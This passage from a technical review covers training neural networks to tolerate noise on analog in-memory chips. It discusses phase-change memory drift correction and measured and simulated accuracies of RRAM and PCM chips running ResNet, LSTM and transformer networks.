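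Borras and colleagues observed such growth in LeNet-5. With batch normalization, the average weight in the noisy layer was 13 to 51 times as large as in networks whose weights they had limited to the range from −1 to 1. Without batch normalization, it was 0.6 to 1.7 times as large. (The Heidelberg thesis with the layer-ranking test describes batch normalization as suppressing this growth, but these ratios suggest the opposite.) Noise training also helped the networks without batch normalization, so larger weights are not the only way to gain robustness.

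Recurrent networks trained with activation noise also develop larger weights. Qin and Vucinic (2018), in *Training Recurrent Neural Networks against Noisy Computations during Inference*, trained an LSTM, a network that processes its input step by step, to read handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. Activation noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered its accuracy from 98.7% to 12.5%. After training with this noise, it scored above 98% at every noise level from 0 to 1. The average squared weight rose from 0.013 to 0.037, so a typical weight was 1.7 times as large.

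An analog chip leaves a network much less room to strengthen its signal by increasing its weights, because the chip scales all weights to its conductance range. The network can still move small weights closer to the maximum, and Borras and colleagues expect this to happen on a physical device, but the stronger sums are more likely to saturate the output converters. Midpoints from networks with unlimited weights therefore probably overstate the noise a chip would tolerate. This includes the results in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, where noise training raised the midpoint from 0.15 to 2.96 for VGG-11 and from 0.49 to 3.02 for ResNet-18.

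Larger weights don't help against multiplicative noise, because it grows with the signal. Networks with batch normalization instead learned to split their activations into two groups, one close to zero and one far from it. Multiplying by a random number leaves a zero at zero and almost always leaves a large value large, so the next layers can still distinguish the groups. For some layers of LeNet-5, multiplicative noise with a standard deviation of 10 billion lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 10 points. Borras and colleagues checked this explanation in a digit classifier by replacing all the values in each group with a single value, and accuracy barely changed.

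This trick works only in narrow conditions. It failed with multiplicative noise in every layer, where all the midpoints were below 1. It also failed in the last layers, apparently because no batch normalization follows them to bring the huge values back into range. Strong additive noise before the multiplication also prevents the trick from working, because it leaves no zeros to preserve.

### Training for a range of noise levels

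Noise-aware training normally assumes one noise level, but the level on a chip can change with temperature, supply voltage and age. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) found in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* that when the noise becomes weaker or stronger, a network trained for the original level is less accurate than one trained for the new level.

Their remedy is to vary the noise level during training. For each image, they draw a level from a normal distribution with mean ασ_train and standard deviation θ, where σ_train is the chip's expected noise level, and then draw a separate error at that level for every activation. On CIFAR-10, α = 0.45 and θ of about 0.4σ_train worked well. With these values, the average training level is 0.45 times the expected level, and about one image in twelve gets noise above the expected level. The group sets α below 1 because varying the noise level shifts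 the network's best performance towards higher noise levels.

The group trained LeNet-5 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on two harder image datasets, CINIC-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They tested each network at noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0 and calculated the area under its accuracy curve. They then divided this area by the area under an ideal curve, which they obtained by training a separate network at each noise level. A score of 100% means that a single network is as accurate, on average across the noise range, as the networks trained for each level. The table shows the scores for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

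| Expected noise level (σ_train) | Trained at that level only | Trained with varying noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 43.2% |
| 0.3 | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 86.5% |
| 1.1 | 75.9% | 96.0% |
| 2.1 | 83.7% | 97.0% |

The paper's best-known figures, an increase from 72.3% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 89.9% on Tiny ImageNet, are also relative areas, not accuracies. At the expected noise level, the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10 differed by at most one percentage point, because the group had chosen α and θ to keep them nearly equal. The benefit therefore appears at other noise levels, and the method adds no training time.

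### Why a 20% fluctuation made no difference

Zhou and colleagues also varied the noise level in 2020 and found no significant effect. They trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with weight noise at 5% or 10% of the weight range. During inference, they drew a new noise level for each batch of images, with a standard deviation of 10% or 20% of the nominal level. In other tests, they gave each weight its own fixed noise level, with the same variation.

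With noise at 10% of the range, the network trained with noise and a teacher scored 92.8% when the noise level varied by 10% between batches, and 92.9% when it varied by 20% both between batches and between weights. Without a teacher, the scores were 91.9% and 91.8%. Repeated runs varied by about 0.2 points, so the 0.1-point differences between the two conditions mean little.

The two studies are compatible because they changed the noise by very different amounts. With a 20% fluctuation, the noise stays within 40% of its nominal level in about 95% of batches, and its average power rises by only 4%. Differences between weights matter even less, since each output adds up the errors of many weights and mostly reflects their average. Wang and colleagues tested networks at noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0, so a network trained for a level of 1 was tested at a tenth to three times that level, and one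 trained for 0.1 at up to 30 times. They chose this range because earlier measurements on analog hardware fell within it, but the noise on a single chip doesn't necessarily vary that much.

The networks of Zhou and colleagues were also fairly insensitive to the noise level. With a teacher network, the one trained for noise at 5% of the range scored about 93.5%, only 0.7 points more than the one trained for 10%. Since doubling the noise lowered accuracy so little, a 20% change could hardly matter much. The same fluctuation would matter more to a network whose accuracy falls steeply as noise increases. The studies also used different types of noise. Zhou and colleagues disturbed clipped weights, while Wang and colleagues disturbed activations by fixed amounts, which a network can partly offset by making its activations larger.

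### Temperature on a real chip

A changing temperature can do more than change the strength of the noise. In *Beyond Noise*, Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a heat gun to warm the BrainScaleS-2 chip from 40 to 90 °C while it multiplied random inputs by random weights. The chip stores its weights digitally. Each weight sets the strength of a current and each input sets how long it flows, so the charge delivered represents their product.

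The group measured each output circuit's average error, which is systematic, and the scatter around that average, which is noise. At 40 °C, the noise was larger than the systematic error in most circuits. Heating reduced both the signal and the noise, and the ratio of noise to signal rose only slightly. The systematic errors changed much more and caused most of the additional error. The size and direction of these changes varied from circuit to circuit.

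Training with random errors that average zero does not prepare a network for such shifts, even if the noise level varies. For a small keyword classifier on this chip, varying the noise level during training helped only modestly more than keeping it fixed, mainly when the chip was hotter or colder than during calibration. Running the chip itself during training generally gave the best results, and calibrating it near its expected operating temperature also helped.

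*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* lists earlier results from the BrainScaleS-2 chip, where simple noise training helped little. A network with 80.8% accuracy in software scored 12.3% on the chip without retraining and 18.4% after training with Gaussian noise. Training with a detailed model of the chip's fixed errors and gradually increasing noise raised this to 41.0%. Training on the chip reached 66.8% but took 652 minutes, compared with about 10 for training with Gaussian noise. Training first with the detailed model and then on the chip gave 70.1% in about 200 minutes.

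### Can noise during inference be useful?

In *Noisy Computations during Inference*, Qin and Vucinic (2018) reported two cases in which noise improved results. They used multiplicative noise, so a level of 0.4 means each output is typically off by 40%. The table first shows how much the noise worsened their results.

| Network and task | No noise | Noise 0.4, ordinary training | Noise 0.4, trained with noise | Noise 1.0, trained with noise | Noise 1.0, with 20 votes |
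|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, digits | 99.5% | 93.5% | 99.3% | 77.7% | 99.5% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 66.9% | 89.1% |
| LSTM, pen strokes of digits | 94.8% | 49.8% | 94.3% | 66.9% | 89.6% |

In the last column, the network processes each input 20 times and gives the most frequent answer. Voting recovers much of the lost accuracy because the noise differs in every run. The 20 runs use 20 times the energy of one, although the first ten provided most of the benefit.

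The LSTM is the first case where noise helped. It scored 96.1% with noise at 0.2 and 20 votes, half a point above the best noiseless result. A single noisy run scored 95.7%, only 0.1 points above the noiseless result, so most of the gain came from voting. Noise makes each run behave like a slightly different network, and combining different networks often improves accuracy on digital hardware too. The pair didn't test whether a vote among several digital networks would have done as well.

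The second case concerns adversarial inputs. Qin and Vucinic simulated an attacker who cannot inspect the target network and so designs altered images to fool a similar one. They had already trained both networks to resist such images. Noise at a level of 0.1 raised the target's accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images from 66.5% to 67.7%, but noise at 0.4 lowered it to 63.4%. On altered images of digits, accuracy rose at best from 97.4% to 97.9%. These gains are small compared with the accuracy that noise can remove on ordinary images, where the DenseNet-40 trained without noise lost 0.6 percentage points at a level of 0.2 and 4 points at 0.4.

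The pair do not claim protection against attackers who know the network's weights. They cite Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who showed that random defences can give a false sense of security against such attackers. An attacker can average over many noisy runs to find changes to an input that work in most of them.

Noise has a clearer use in Bayesian neural networks, which represent each weight as a range of plausible values. The network processes an input several times with different random values for the weights, and if the answers differ, the prediction is uncertain. The Heidelberg thesis describes experiments in which fluctuations in chaotic light provide the randomness, so a computer does not have to generate it. The researchers control the size of these fluctuations to match the variances the network needs, which they cannot do with most of the noise in an analog chip.

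## ResNet-32 stored on a phase-change memory chip

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from simulated noise, but Joshi and colleagues stored a complete image classifier in real phase-change memory cells and tracked its accuracy for a day. The classifier was a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 with 361,722 weights. Each weight used two cells of a prototype chip, for a total of 723,444 cells. The group had narrowed some layers of the standard design so that every layer would fit on a 512 by 512 crossbar.

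The chip only stored the weights. At set times during the day, the group read the cells one by one, converted the conductances back into weights and ran the test images through the network in software. The experiment therefore includes every cell's programming error, read noise and drift, as well as the defective cells. It leaves out the errors that arise when a whole column is read at once, such as voltage drop, because the cells' currents were never summed on a shared wire.

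### How the measured noise set the training noise

Before writing the weights to the chip, the group retrained the network with simulated noise. They chose the noise level using only the typical error they had measured in the cells, 0.94 microsiemens, which is 3.8% of the maximum conductance of 25 microsiemens. Since the largest weight in each layer maps to that maximum, the same ratio applies to the weights. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.5, every weight gets a random error with a standard deviation of 0.019.

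This rule makes the noise throughout a layer depend on the layer's largest weight, so the group clipped the weights after every update to keep outliers from raising the noise. Clipping also makes better use of the conductance range. If the largest weight is ten standard deviations from zero, a weight one standard deviation from zero gets only 2.5 microsiemens. Clipping at two standard deviations raises that to 12.5 microsiemens.

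The retraining started from the ordinarily trained network. To choose the learning rates, the group switched on the noise and measured the network's reduced accuracy on the training images. They then found the point in the original training run where the network had first reached that accuracy, and repeated the learning rates from there on. Leaving out any one of the clipping, the pretrained start or this schedule lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point.

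The noise level didn't have to be exact. Networks trained with noise of up to about 8% of the maximum weight came close to the software baseline accuracy of 93.87% when tested without noise. When training and testing used equal noise of up to 5%, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the baseline.

The group also simulated the transfer to PCM for networks trained in other ways. Training with noise on the weights gave 93.7% accuracy, and ordinary training did worst. A network trained with 4-bit weights lost more than one percentage point, even though 4 bits is roughly the precision of these cells, so training for rounding errors was a poor substitute for training with random ones. The type of random noise mattered less. After some tuning, adding noise to the layers' inputs or outputs, or only to the input images, worked about as well as adding it to the weights. Weight noise needed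 no such tuning, and the networks trained with it kept their accuracy better as the cells aged.

### What drift did to the accuracy

About 25 seconds after programming, ResNet-32 classified 93.75% of the test images correctly, 0.12 percentage points below the software baseline. The group had not screened the chip for defective cells. Without correction for drift, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds.

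By then the conductances had fallen by only about a fifth. In a network with only weights and ReLU functions, an equal loss in every cell would shrink all the final scores by the same factor, without changing which was highest. But the constants that batch normalization subtracts and adds don't shrink with the signal, so they increasingly determine the result as the signal weakens from layer to layer. In a plain stack of 31 layers, losing a fifth at each layer would leave a thousandth of the signal. The shortcuts in ResNet-32 slow this decline, but evidently not enough.

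### Correction with one scale factor per layer

The simpler of the group's two corrections, global drift compensation, works as follows:

1. After programming, the chip stores the total current that a chosen set of columns should deliver when every row receives the same known voltage.
2. Later, while no images are waiting, it applies that voltage again and measures the total current of the same columns.
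3. It divides the new total by the stored one. If the current has fallen from 60 to 43 units, the result is 0.72.
4. Until the next calibration, it divides all outputs of the layer by this number.

The method can work with only a few columns, although the experiment used all of them. The chip can merge the scale factor with batch normalization, so inference needs no extra arithmetic. The method also doesn't require a model of drift or a record of when the cells were written. It kept accuracy on the PCM chip above 92.6% for a day.

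### Correction by recalibrating batch normalization

The second method, adaptive batch normalization statistics update (AdaBS), replaces the stored means and variances with values measured on the drifted weights:

1. The chip processes a batch of 200 training images.
2. At each batch normalization step, a digital circuit calculates the mean and variance of every column's outputs over the batch. It normalizes the batch with these values, so the next layer receives corrected inputs.
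3. It blends the new values into the stored ones, for example μ ← pμ + (1 − p)μ_batch for the mean.
4. After 13 batches, the chip returns to normal inference with the updated values.

The number p sets how slowly the old values fade. After n batches, their weight is pⁿ. With p = 0.9, they would still have a weight of 25% after 13 batches, so the statistics would partly describe the undrifted network. The group used p = 0.015^(1/n), which reduces the weight of the old values to 1.5% after all n batches, whatever n is. The group didn't change the scale and shift that batch normalization learns in training, because that would have required retraining the network on the PCM cells.

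With this method, accuracy stayed above 93.5% for a day, 0.9 points higher than with a single scale factor. In a simulation of a year, the advantage grew to 1.8 points.

This method also needs more memory and computation. The 2,600 calibration images are stored outside the chip, which has to load and process them for every calibration. One calibration takes about half the digital arithmetic that batch normalization needs when classifying all 10,000 test images. A device that is often idle has time for this, and inference itself is no slower. The last layer of ResNet-32 has no batch normalization, so the method cannot correct it.

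### Why differences between cells remain

Both methods correct a column's output rather than the individual cells. Suppose a layer has two columns, A and B, with two cells each, and the cells drift by different amounts. The last two columns of the table show the conductances that would produce the corrected outputs without any correction.

| Cell | Intended (µS) | After drift (µS) | One factor for the layer | One factor per column |
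|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, input 1 | 20 | 16 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| A, input 2 | 10 | 6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| B, input 1 | 10 | 7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| B, input 2 | 20 | 14 | 19.5 | 20.0 |

The single factor makes A too strong and B slightly too weak. Recalibrated batch normalization scales each column separately and also corrects its average output. The figures assume that the two inputs vary independently and by the same amount. Recalibration restores B completely, because both of its cells lost 30%. It gives A's output the right spread, but input 1 still counts for too much and input 2 for too little. No scale or offset applied to the whole column can correct that. In a real layer, hundreds of cells may share one scale and one offset.

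Joshi and colleagues traced the steady loss of accuracy under the single scale factor to these differences in drift, and the smaller fluctuations to 1/f noise. Recalibration reduces both effects but doesn't eliminate them. The chip would have to rewrite the cells to remove the differences in drift.

### ResNet-34 on ImageNet, in simulation

ResNet-34 has 21.8 million weights, far too many for an array of one million cells. The group therefore simulated it with a model that was based on measurements of the PCM cells and had reproduced the accuracy curve of ResNet-32. All the ImageNet results below are simulated top-1 accuracies.

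Right after the transfer to PCM, the network trained with noise scored 71.6%, about 6 points more than networks with ordinary or 4-bit training. Accuracy was much more sensitive to noise on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. When all layers had the same relative noise, accuracy fell by more than half a point even at a noise level of about 1.2% of the maximum weight. Accuracy with the simulated cells was higher than a uniform noise level of 3.8% would suggest, perhaps because many weights map to low conductances, which have smaller absolute errors.

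After a simulated year, accuracy with recalibrated batch normalization was 7 points higher than with a single scale factor. The calibration used 1,300 images, 0.1% of the training set.

Keeping the first and last layers digital raised initial accuracy by only 0.3 points, to 71.9%, but the benefit grew as the cells aged. This change and recalibration together kept accuracy above 71% for the year. The two layers contain less than 3% of the weights and account for about 3% of the multiplications, so most of the computation can still run in analog memory.

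### Complete chips

Later chips perform the weighted sums in hardware, so their results include the circuit errors missing from the ResNet-32 experiment. Wan, Kubendran and colleagues tested a 48-core chip in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (2022). Two IBM teams used PCM. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues ran image and text networks in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022), and Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues ran speech networks in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023).

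| Hardware | Network and task | Software | Hardware result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCM cells, sums in software (Joshi and colleagues) | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 93.87% | 93.75% |
| Resistive RAM chip (Wan and colleagues) | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.03% (4-bit weights) | 83.67%, or 85.66% after fine-tuning |
| 64-core PCM chip (Le Gallo and colleagues) | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 93.67% | 92.81% |
| PCM speech chip (Ambrogio and colleagues) | Spoken keywords | 86.75% | 86.14% |
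| Five PCM speech chips (Ambrogio and colleagues) | Transcription, word error rate | 7.45% | 9.48%, or 9.26% with an expanded first layer |

The networks differ, so the accuracy gap between software and hardware is more informative than the accuracy itself. For image classification, the gap was 0.12 percentage points when software computed the sums and 0.86 points on the best complete chip.

#### The resistive RAM chip

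Wan and colleagues' chip calculated all the weighted sums of ResNet-20 in analog, with two cells per weight, and handled the activation functions and batch normalization. A second, programmable chip on the same board stored intermediate results, combined the partial sums of layers that were split across cores, and did the average pooling.

To calibrate each layer, the group ran training images through it and searched for the input voltage at which the outputs best used the converters' range. They also recorded the converters' offsets so the chip could cancel them. Random test inputs would not have worked, because they produced a very different distribution of outputs from real images.

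In simulation, training with noise raised accuracy from 25.3% to 86.0%. The real chip scored 2.3 points lower. The simulation modelled only the converters' limits and the way resistive cells relax after programming, as earlier studies usually had. It left out coupling between wires and voltage drop, which gets worse when many cores draw current at the same time. A simulation based on good measurements of single cells can therefore still overestimate the accuracy of a whole chip.

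The group recovered most of the difference by fine-tuning the network with the chip in the loop. They wrote the first layer to the chip, ran the training images through it and used the measured outputs to retrain all the later layers in software. They then did the same for each remaining layer in turn. This adjusted each later layer to compensate for the actual errors of the layers before it, and the group never had to rewrite a cell. However, a manufacturer would have to repeat the procedure for every chip, which Joshi and colleagues had chosen generic noise training to avoid.

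After fine-tuning, the chip was 1.4 points less accurate than software that also used 4-bit weights and low-precision activations. The gap to full-precision software is wider, because just rounding the input images to 4 bits lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

#### IBM's 64-core chip

IBM's chip can hold about 4.2 million weights, using four PCM cells for each. It computed the weighted sums of ResNet-9 in analog form and handled the batch normalization, ReLU and shortcuts in its own digital circuits. Max-pooling ran in software, and a separate chip on the test board carried the activations between layers.

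Le Gallo and colleagues calibrated the converters once, correcting the offset, gain and curvature of each one's response, and did not recalibrate them for each network. Such a chip would be much easier to use than one that needs tuning for every new set of weights. However, they did train the networks for analog hardware, using twice the programming noise measured earlier on PCM cells, adding noise to the outputs and simulating 8-bit converters.

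The chip's accuracy was 92.81% when up to two cells shared the value of a weight and 92.23% when only one cell held it. Unlike in the resistive RAM experiment, a simulation that included only the measured weight errors and the rounding in the digital circuits nearly matched the measured result, so the chip's other circuit errors mattered little for this network. The weight errors caused most of the loss of accuracy. Even after the group rescaled each core's outputs, the errors of the matrix multiplications grew over time because the cells drifted at different rates.

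IBM Research presented the chip as the first analog one to match digital chips at computer vision tasks, but it made slightly more mistakes than the software on the CIFAR-10 test set, 719 against 633. For all the experiments, the group used a more accurate but less energy-efficient mode that splits each multiplication into four passes, one for each combination of positive and negative weights and inputs. This mode performs at most 2.5 trillion operations per joule, against 9.8 trillion for the faster single-pass mode.

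The chip also ran two LSTMs, one of which generated image captions and used all 64 cores. Its captions sometimes differed from the software version's, but the two sets had almost identical average quality scores.

#### Speech recognition

Ambrogio and colleagues tested a small network that recognizes keywords and a large one that transcribes speech. The small network had been trained with noise on its weights and activations. After the initial audio processing, it ran entirely on the chip, including ReLU, which was computed in analog form. They compared each column's outputs with the correct values for 1,000 inputs, rewrote the weights with a correction factor for that column, and used spare rows of cells to remove the remaining offset.

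They also stored every weight twice, once with its sign reversed. The chip multiplied the input by the first copy and the negated input by the second, then added the results. The two products should be equal, and adding them cancels fixed asymmetries in the circuits. This doubled the number of cells and took extra time, but brought the chip within 0.6 points of the software.

The transcription network has 45 million weights and comes from MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark. The group did not retrain it, so the test shows what direct mapping can achieve with careful calibration. To find the sensitive layers beforehand, they rounded the weights of one layer at a time in software. The small final layer was among the most sensitive, so they kept it digital. They stored two copies of the weights of the sensitive early layers and put 99.9% of all weights in analog memory, spread over five chips.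 Software applied the activation functions and each column's scale and offset, which the group had fitted on 2,000 training inputs.

The five chips were not connected, so the group ran all 2,513 recordings through the first chip, saved the outputs and fed them to the next. Each layer alone stayed within the benchmark's tolerance, but errors built up along the chain, and the total loss was larger than the sum of the individual layers' losses.

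The group reduced the effect of errors in the first layer, which did the most damage, without retraining. They multiplied the input x by a fixed random matrix M with more rows than x has entries, and stored W M⁺ in place of the weights W, where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. Since M⁺M leaves x unchanged, the result is still Wx, but each sum uses more cells, whose independent errors partly cancel. This lowered the word error rate from 9.48% to 9.26%.

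The group called this near-software accuracy because the share of correct words was 98.1% of the software's, but the chips made 24% more mistakes. The benchmark requires 99% of the original accuracy, which corresponds to an error rate of 8.38%. The transcription network missed this limit, although the keyword network met its own 99% limit. Retraining with noise might have narrowed the gap, but the group didn't try it on this network.

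More than a week later, without recalibration, the error rate had risen only to 9.89%. This is surprising, because ResNet-32 fell to guessing within 17 minutes. The group credits averaging across many weights, but averaging cannot cancel a loss that all cells share. Timing may explain part of the difference, since drift slows as cells age. With the drift exponent of 0.06 from the ResNet-32 experiment, cells calibrated a day after writing would lose another 12% of their conductance over the following week, compared with 20% between 25 and 1,000 seconds. The LSTM's activation functions also flatten large values, so errors in those values have little effect.

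#### Chips of 2025 and 2026

IBM has since extended its PCM work to language models. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (Mackin, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy 1.8% lower than in software.

Other designers use analog memory for only part of the work. Wen, Hung and colleagues (2024) combined resistive memory with digital SRAM in one processor, citing the accuracy loss of purely resistive designs as one reason. A team led by the chipmaker TSMC developed the combination further in *A mixed-precision memristor and SRAM compute-in-memory AI processor* (Khwa, Wen and colleagues, 2025). The combination resembles the choice to keep the first and last layers of ResNet-34 digital, except that the digital part is also in-memory hardware.

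*SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a 2026 research chip from the start-up TetraMem and the memory maker SK hynix that uses two arrays of resistive cells together to compensate for programming errors. This method can correct individual weights, which neither of the drift corrections for ResNet-32 can do, but it needs extra cells and would have to be repeated if conductances later changed. The chip's accuracy of 80.36% equalled that of its software model. Like the software model for the 2022 resistive RAM chip, that model had only 4-bit precision, so the comparison leaves out any accuracy lost by rounding.

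TetraMem is also preparing a commercial chip, the MLX300, for audio, vision and small language models. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that it will hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights, about 15 times as many as IBM's 64-core chip. The company had just completed the design for manufacturing in October 2026, so the chip's efficiency figures of 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule are targets rather than measurements.

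## Eleven networks compared on one simulated analog chip

The complete chips of 2022 and 2023 ran different networks on different hardware, so their results don't show which kinds of network suit analog memory best. Rasch and colleagues simulated one phase-change memory chip and ran eleven networks on it: six convolutional image classifiers, three recurrent networks for speech and text, and two transformers, which process all the words of a text together and relate them through attention layers. Earlier studies had usually tested one or two networks, and each study made its own hardware assumptions. *Analog AI*, the group's short account of the work, points out that this made their results hard to compare.

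### The networks and the chip

The smallest network is the ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 that Joshi and colleagues had stored in real PCM cells. WideResNet-16 sorts CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. The other four image classifiers use ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-50, which is a ResNet-50 with wider layers.

One of the recurrent networks is an LSTM that predicts the next word of a text from a vocabulary of 10,000. The other two transcribe telephone conversations. One of these is an LSTM with 30 million weights that passes its output to a conventional digital decoder. The other, RNN-T, has 57 million weights and produces the characters itself.

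The transformers, BERT and ALBERT, classify sentences and pairs of sentences. They have the same structure, but ALBERT uses one set of weights for all twelve layers, so it needs only 7.8 million analog weights, compared with 85 million for BERT.

The simulated chip has crossbars of 512 by 512 weights, 8-bit converters and one pair of cells per weight. Its programming error, drift and read noise are based on measurements of real PCM cells. Activation functions and the multiplications inside the attention layers are computed digitally, as are the first and last layers of the four ImageNet networks. The simulator is part of AIHWKit, a free toolkit from IBM. Le Gallo and colleagues compared AIHWKit with four other toolkits and listed it as the only one that supports transformers, although it doesn't estimate speed or energy use.

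### The error of one matrix product

To describe the precision of an array independently of any network, the group uses the matrix-product error:

ε = (average of ‖y − ỹ‖) / (average of ‖y‖)

Here y is the list of exact outputs for an input, ỹ is the list of analog outputs, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squares. In the two-by-two example, the inputs 1 and 0.5 give exact outputs of 0.60 and 0.55, with a length of 0.81. The errors are −0.055 and 0.04, with a length of 0.068. For the inputs 1 and 0, the output length is 0.85 and the error length is 0.05. The average lengths are 0.83 for the outputs and 0.059 for the errors, so the matrix-product error is 0.059/0.83, or 7%. The errors changed the answer for the first input but not for the second, which the measure cannot show because it does not include the margin between classes.

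When the weights have a bell-shaped distribution, the simulated chip's error is about 15% before drift, close to the effect of rounding the weights or inputs to 4 bits. Outliers raise the error quickly because they leave most cells with low conductances and weak currents, while the output noise and the converter steps stay the same size.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

A two-class network that guesses is right half the time, and a network with 1,000 classes almost never. To compare such different tasks, Rasch and colleagues calculate what this field often calls normalized accuracy too, but with the guesses taken out. This chance-corrected accuracy is

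A = 1 − (e_analog − e_software) / (e_chance − e_software)

where each e is an error rate: on the analog chip, in software, and for random guessing. A value of 100% means no loss, and 0% means the network does no better than guessing.

ResNet-18 has an error of 30.5% in software, which is 69.4 points below the 99.9% error of guessing among 1,000 classes. In the February 2023 preprint of the study, Rasch and colleagues reported an error of 47.9% one hour after direct mapping. The network had therefore lost 17.4 of those 69.4 points, or 25.1%, and kept 74.9%. The version published that August gives an error of 38.0%, which means the network kept 89.2%.

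Dividing the two accuracies gives nearly the same result with 1,000 classes, but not with two. If a two-class network's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, it keeps 78% of its accuracy but only half of its advantage over random guessing.

The group's target, "iso-accuracy", is a chance-corrected accuracy above 99%. This allows the error of ResNet-18 to rise from 30.5% to 31.2%. The error of ResNet-32 can rise from 5.8% to 6.6%, which is 15% more mistakes, while the word predictor, which is wrong 72.9% of the time in software, can make only 0.4% more. A very accurate network can therefore meet the target and still make noticeably more mistakes than its software version.

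### Results after an hour and after a year

The table gives the chance-corrected accuracies from the published version. Each is an average over repeated simulations with new random errors. The drift correction is a single scale factor per array.

| Network and task | Direct mapping, 1 hour | Direct mapping, 1 year | Retrained, 1 hour | Retrained, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 84.9% | 98.6% | 96.7% |
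| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 86.6% | 100.3% | 98.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 89.2% | 75.4% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 83.4% | 70.6% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 86.5% | 62.1% | 98.1% | 92.9% |
| WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 83.9% | 68.1% | 97.2% | 93.4% |
| BERT, text (one task, then eight) | 83.9% | 73.9% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| ALBERT, text (one task, then eight) | 66.8% | 67.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
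| LSTM, speech | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| LSTM, next word | 99.2% | 97.7% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| RNN-T, speech | 99.4% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 98.9% |

After retraining, five of the eleven networks reached the target at one hour: all three recurrent networks, BERT and WideResNet-16. Only the two LSTMs still met it after a year. Across all eleven, retraining reduced the average loss at one hour from 11.3% to 1.1%.

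In the BERT and ALBERT rows, the direct-mapping results come from a single task, while the retrained results are averages over eight tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of retraining.

WideResNet-16 did slightly better on the simulated chip than in software, with an error of 19.8% instead of 20.0%. Rasch and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise, which can stop a network from memorizing its training examples. But this network was also trained for 80 more passes through the data and with a software teacher, and the software version had neither. A digital network with the same extra training might have improved as well.

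Drift helped the speech networks at first. The LSTM's word error rate was 21.4% one second after direct mapping, 15.4% after an hour, and 14.8% after a day. The group explains that lower conductances produce smaller currents, which fit better into the fixed range of the output converters.

Over longer periods, drift is harmful even with the correction. A typical cell set to half the maximum conductance loses about half its conductance in a year. The correction then doubles the outputs, but it also doubles the output noise and the rounding error that the converters already added.

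A network can lose more accuracy than others on the chip and still be the best choice. At one hour, WideResNet-50 had the lowest chance-corrected accuracy of all the retrained networks, but its error of 23.8% was the lowest of the four ImageNet networks. ResNet-50, which had lost less accuracy, had an error of 24.8%.

### How clipping changed the results of direct mapping

The preprint's method clipped the weights of each array at 2.5 times their spread before direct mapping. The published method omits this step, and some of its errors at one hour are higher than in the preprint while others are lower.

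| Network | Software error | Preprint, with clipping | Published, without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.5% | 47.9% | 38.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 47.4% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 32.5% | 36.5% |
| BERT, one task | 14.6% | 16.0% | 22.9% |
| RNN-T | 11.8% | 28.2% | 12.3% |

Clipping makes better use of the conductance range but removes the largest weights, which some networks apparently need more than others. It is the obvious candidate to explain the differences between the preprint and the published version, though other details may also have changed. RNN-T shows the most striking difference, losing almost a fifth of its advantage over guessing in the preprint but less than 1% in the published version. The robustness of recurrent networks under direct mapping therefore depends on how developers scale the weights.

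Retraining made the results much less dependent on this choice. Each retrained network's error at one hour differed by at most 1.3 points between the two versions.

### What the retraining consisted of

The group started from ordinarily trained networks and continued training them in a simulation of the whole chip, except for drift. The simulated errors on the weights followed the measured PCM errors instead of having the same size everywhere. For most networks, the group made these errors two to five times as large as on the chip. Training also adjusted the input range of each array and the digital scale of each column, which determine which activations and weights are clipped. One retrained network works for every chip of the same design, because the training used no measurements of an individual chip.

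In the preprint, Rasch and colleagues retrained ResNet-32 with different kinds of noise left out, then tested every version on the full simulated chip to separate each kind's contribution.

| Simulated during retraining | Error after 1 hour | Error after 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 11.9% | 22.6% |
| Limited ranges and rounding, no noise | 8.0% | 11.4% |
| The same, with fast read noise | 7.6% | 10.5% |
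| The same, with output noise | 7.4% | 10.3% |
| Adapted method of Joshi and colleagues | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| Full method | 7.1% | 8.4% |

Training without any random noise produced about four-fifths of the improvement, whether the cells had aged for an hour or a year. Much of the accuracy ResNet-32 loses under direct mapping therefore comes from a poor fit between the network and the chip's fixed ranges. Adding the full simulation of weight errors helped most when the cells had aged for a year.

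Learning from a software teacher clearly helped in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues but made less difference here. It helped when training was short, but with longer training the benefit disappeared for most networks, except the LSTM for speech and WideResNet-16.

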